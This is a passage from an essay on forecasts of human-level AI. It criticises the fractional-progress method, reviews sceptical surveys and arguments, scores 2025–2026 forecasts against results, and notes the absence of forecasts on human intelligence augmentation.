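If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/0.05 = 400 years at the same pace, of which 380 remain. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this method to Hanson's answers and to a similar question in its own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents to the 2016 survey reported progress since they entered their field, however long ago that was.

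| Who answered | Median years to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts (about 15) | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field (38) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field (69) | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107) | 36 |

Newcomers had seen only the recent, faster years, which probably explains part of the gap. Two-thirds of the people in the 2016 survey said progress in their field was speeding up.

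At the 1% a year implied by Cardie's 2013 answer, language processing would have been about a third of the way to human level in 2026 and would have reached it in about 2093. But chatbots were conversing fluently by 2023. The method assumes a constant rate of progress, so it greatly overestimates the time needed if ability grows exponentially. A field that is 5% of the way to human level needs to improve 20-fold. If its ability doubles every two years, that takes less than nine years rather than 380.

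Hanson based his own forecast on a different sign, AI's share of the economy, which he said was tiny and rising very slowly. In an undated article, *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave a median date of about 2150 for computers surpassing humans and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years. AI's share is still small but is no longer rising slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, about a thousandth of world output.

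### Doubts about the method and about the date

The most quoted sceptical figure of recent years comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Two-thirds of all respondents worked in universities and about a fifth in companies.

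That question was about a method, not the goal. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the accompanying report found in current systems, including in long-term planning, continual learning and memory of particular events. But the report's chapter on robots and other agents with bodies says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond. AAAI (2025) has a chapter on each of 17 topics, so this may not be the view of everyone who answered. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had made a similar distinction. About a third expected methods that were still completely unknown to contribute, but very few thought the goal would probably never be reached.

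Other sceptics doubt the date. In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI by about 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, while expecting that some later approach would eventually do better than language models. The definition was strict. An AGI had to match people in how few examples it needs, how reliably it works, how well it handles new problems and how original its ideas are. The argument ran roughly as follows:

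1. Benchmarks reward memory, because a computer has to be able to grade the answers.
2. On real work, AI has brought small gains or even losses.
3. Larger models are bringing smaller improvements, and suitable training text will run out.
4. Models are very poor at acting on their own, and there is too little data to teach them.
5. A new approach is very unlikely to get from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

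Parts of this argument are now out of date. The writer suggested an unfamiliar video game as a test that models would fail, but Astra has since learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer actions than people take. Models have also become much better at acting on their own. The point about learning from few examples is harder to answer. A commenter objected to the last step, pointing out that language models went from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing most written exams in seven years. The writer replied that even those seven years had not produced AGI.

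The estimate of below 0.1% is too low even if the reasons for it are good. The writer was a little over 95% confident in it. If there is a 4% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, that possibility alone contributes 0.4%, four times the stated maximum. Defending a figure below 0.1% requires near certainty about the argument as well as its conclusion.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports two milder forecasts. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, pushed back his estimate for AGI to 2034. Tim Dettmers, who studies hardware efficiency, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. One of his reasons was that a recent generation of AI chips did about 1.8 times as much work for the same power as the one before it, but the next did only about 1.5 times as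 much as that. Progress did not stall in the year after he wrote, so his forecast now requires a sudden stall.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI forecasts made since early 2025 with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

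| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
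| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem (over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, and its median was wrong by 28 years. Sarma and colleagues report that experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel disagreed widely about a similar question in 2025. A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The result should make us trust the high group more, by a factor of about 81/30, or 2.7, though the low group weren't necessarily unreasonable, because things with a 30% chance often happen.

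Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read scores in the same way that makes Hanson's method misleading, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny although it may take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters did better in other checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on the original OSWorld, where the result was 72.6%, and were 20 points too low on the security test Cybench. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier review of 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. The errors therefore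 varied, though the 2025 forecasts that missed were mostly too low.

These errors are relevant to the final goal only to the extent that the same causes affect both. They undermine an important premise for sceptics who predicted that language models were about to stop improving, but do little to weaken the case of those who think machines will fail at learning on the job and made no prediction about FrontierMath. Most of the abilities that arrived earlier than forecast were also ones whose results a computer can check. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, which depend on much more than such abilities.

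The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. The version that allowed for impossibility gave a 15% chance of success in the next three steps, a 60% chance that the goal was possible but further off, and a 25% chance that it was impossible. If the surprising progress in mathematics had an 80% chance of happening if the goal is near and a 20% chance otherwise, the chance of impossibility falls to 17%. But if the progress was also 80% likely in the case where some unrelated barrier makes the goal impossible, the chance of impossibility rises to 45%, because the progress is then evidence only against the goal being possible but distant. Choosing between these answers requires saying what the barrier is and what it should prevent machines from doing, and few forecasters do.

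### The missing forecasts of augmentation

Forecasts about raising human intelligence are much rarer, and none of these surveys asked for one. Their closest questions were about understanding the brain. At the 2006 conference, 21% said that people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% said that people would never understand how its control is organised well enough to do so. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of respondents from the AGI conferences considered copying brains (whole brain emulation) a promising route to machine intelligence, but none of the highly cited AI researchers did. All these questions concern building machines, though, and someone could improve a brain without being able to simulate it.

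Intelligence augmentation has no agreed target, so a useful survey would need a specific one, such as a treatment that raises healthy adults' IQ scores by 15 points in a randomised trial, with the gain still present a year later. Researchers could then ask geneticists, neurosurgeons and psychologists how likely this is by 2040 and by 2100, and how likely it is never to happen.
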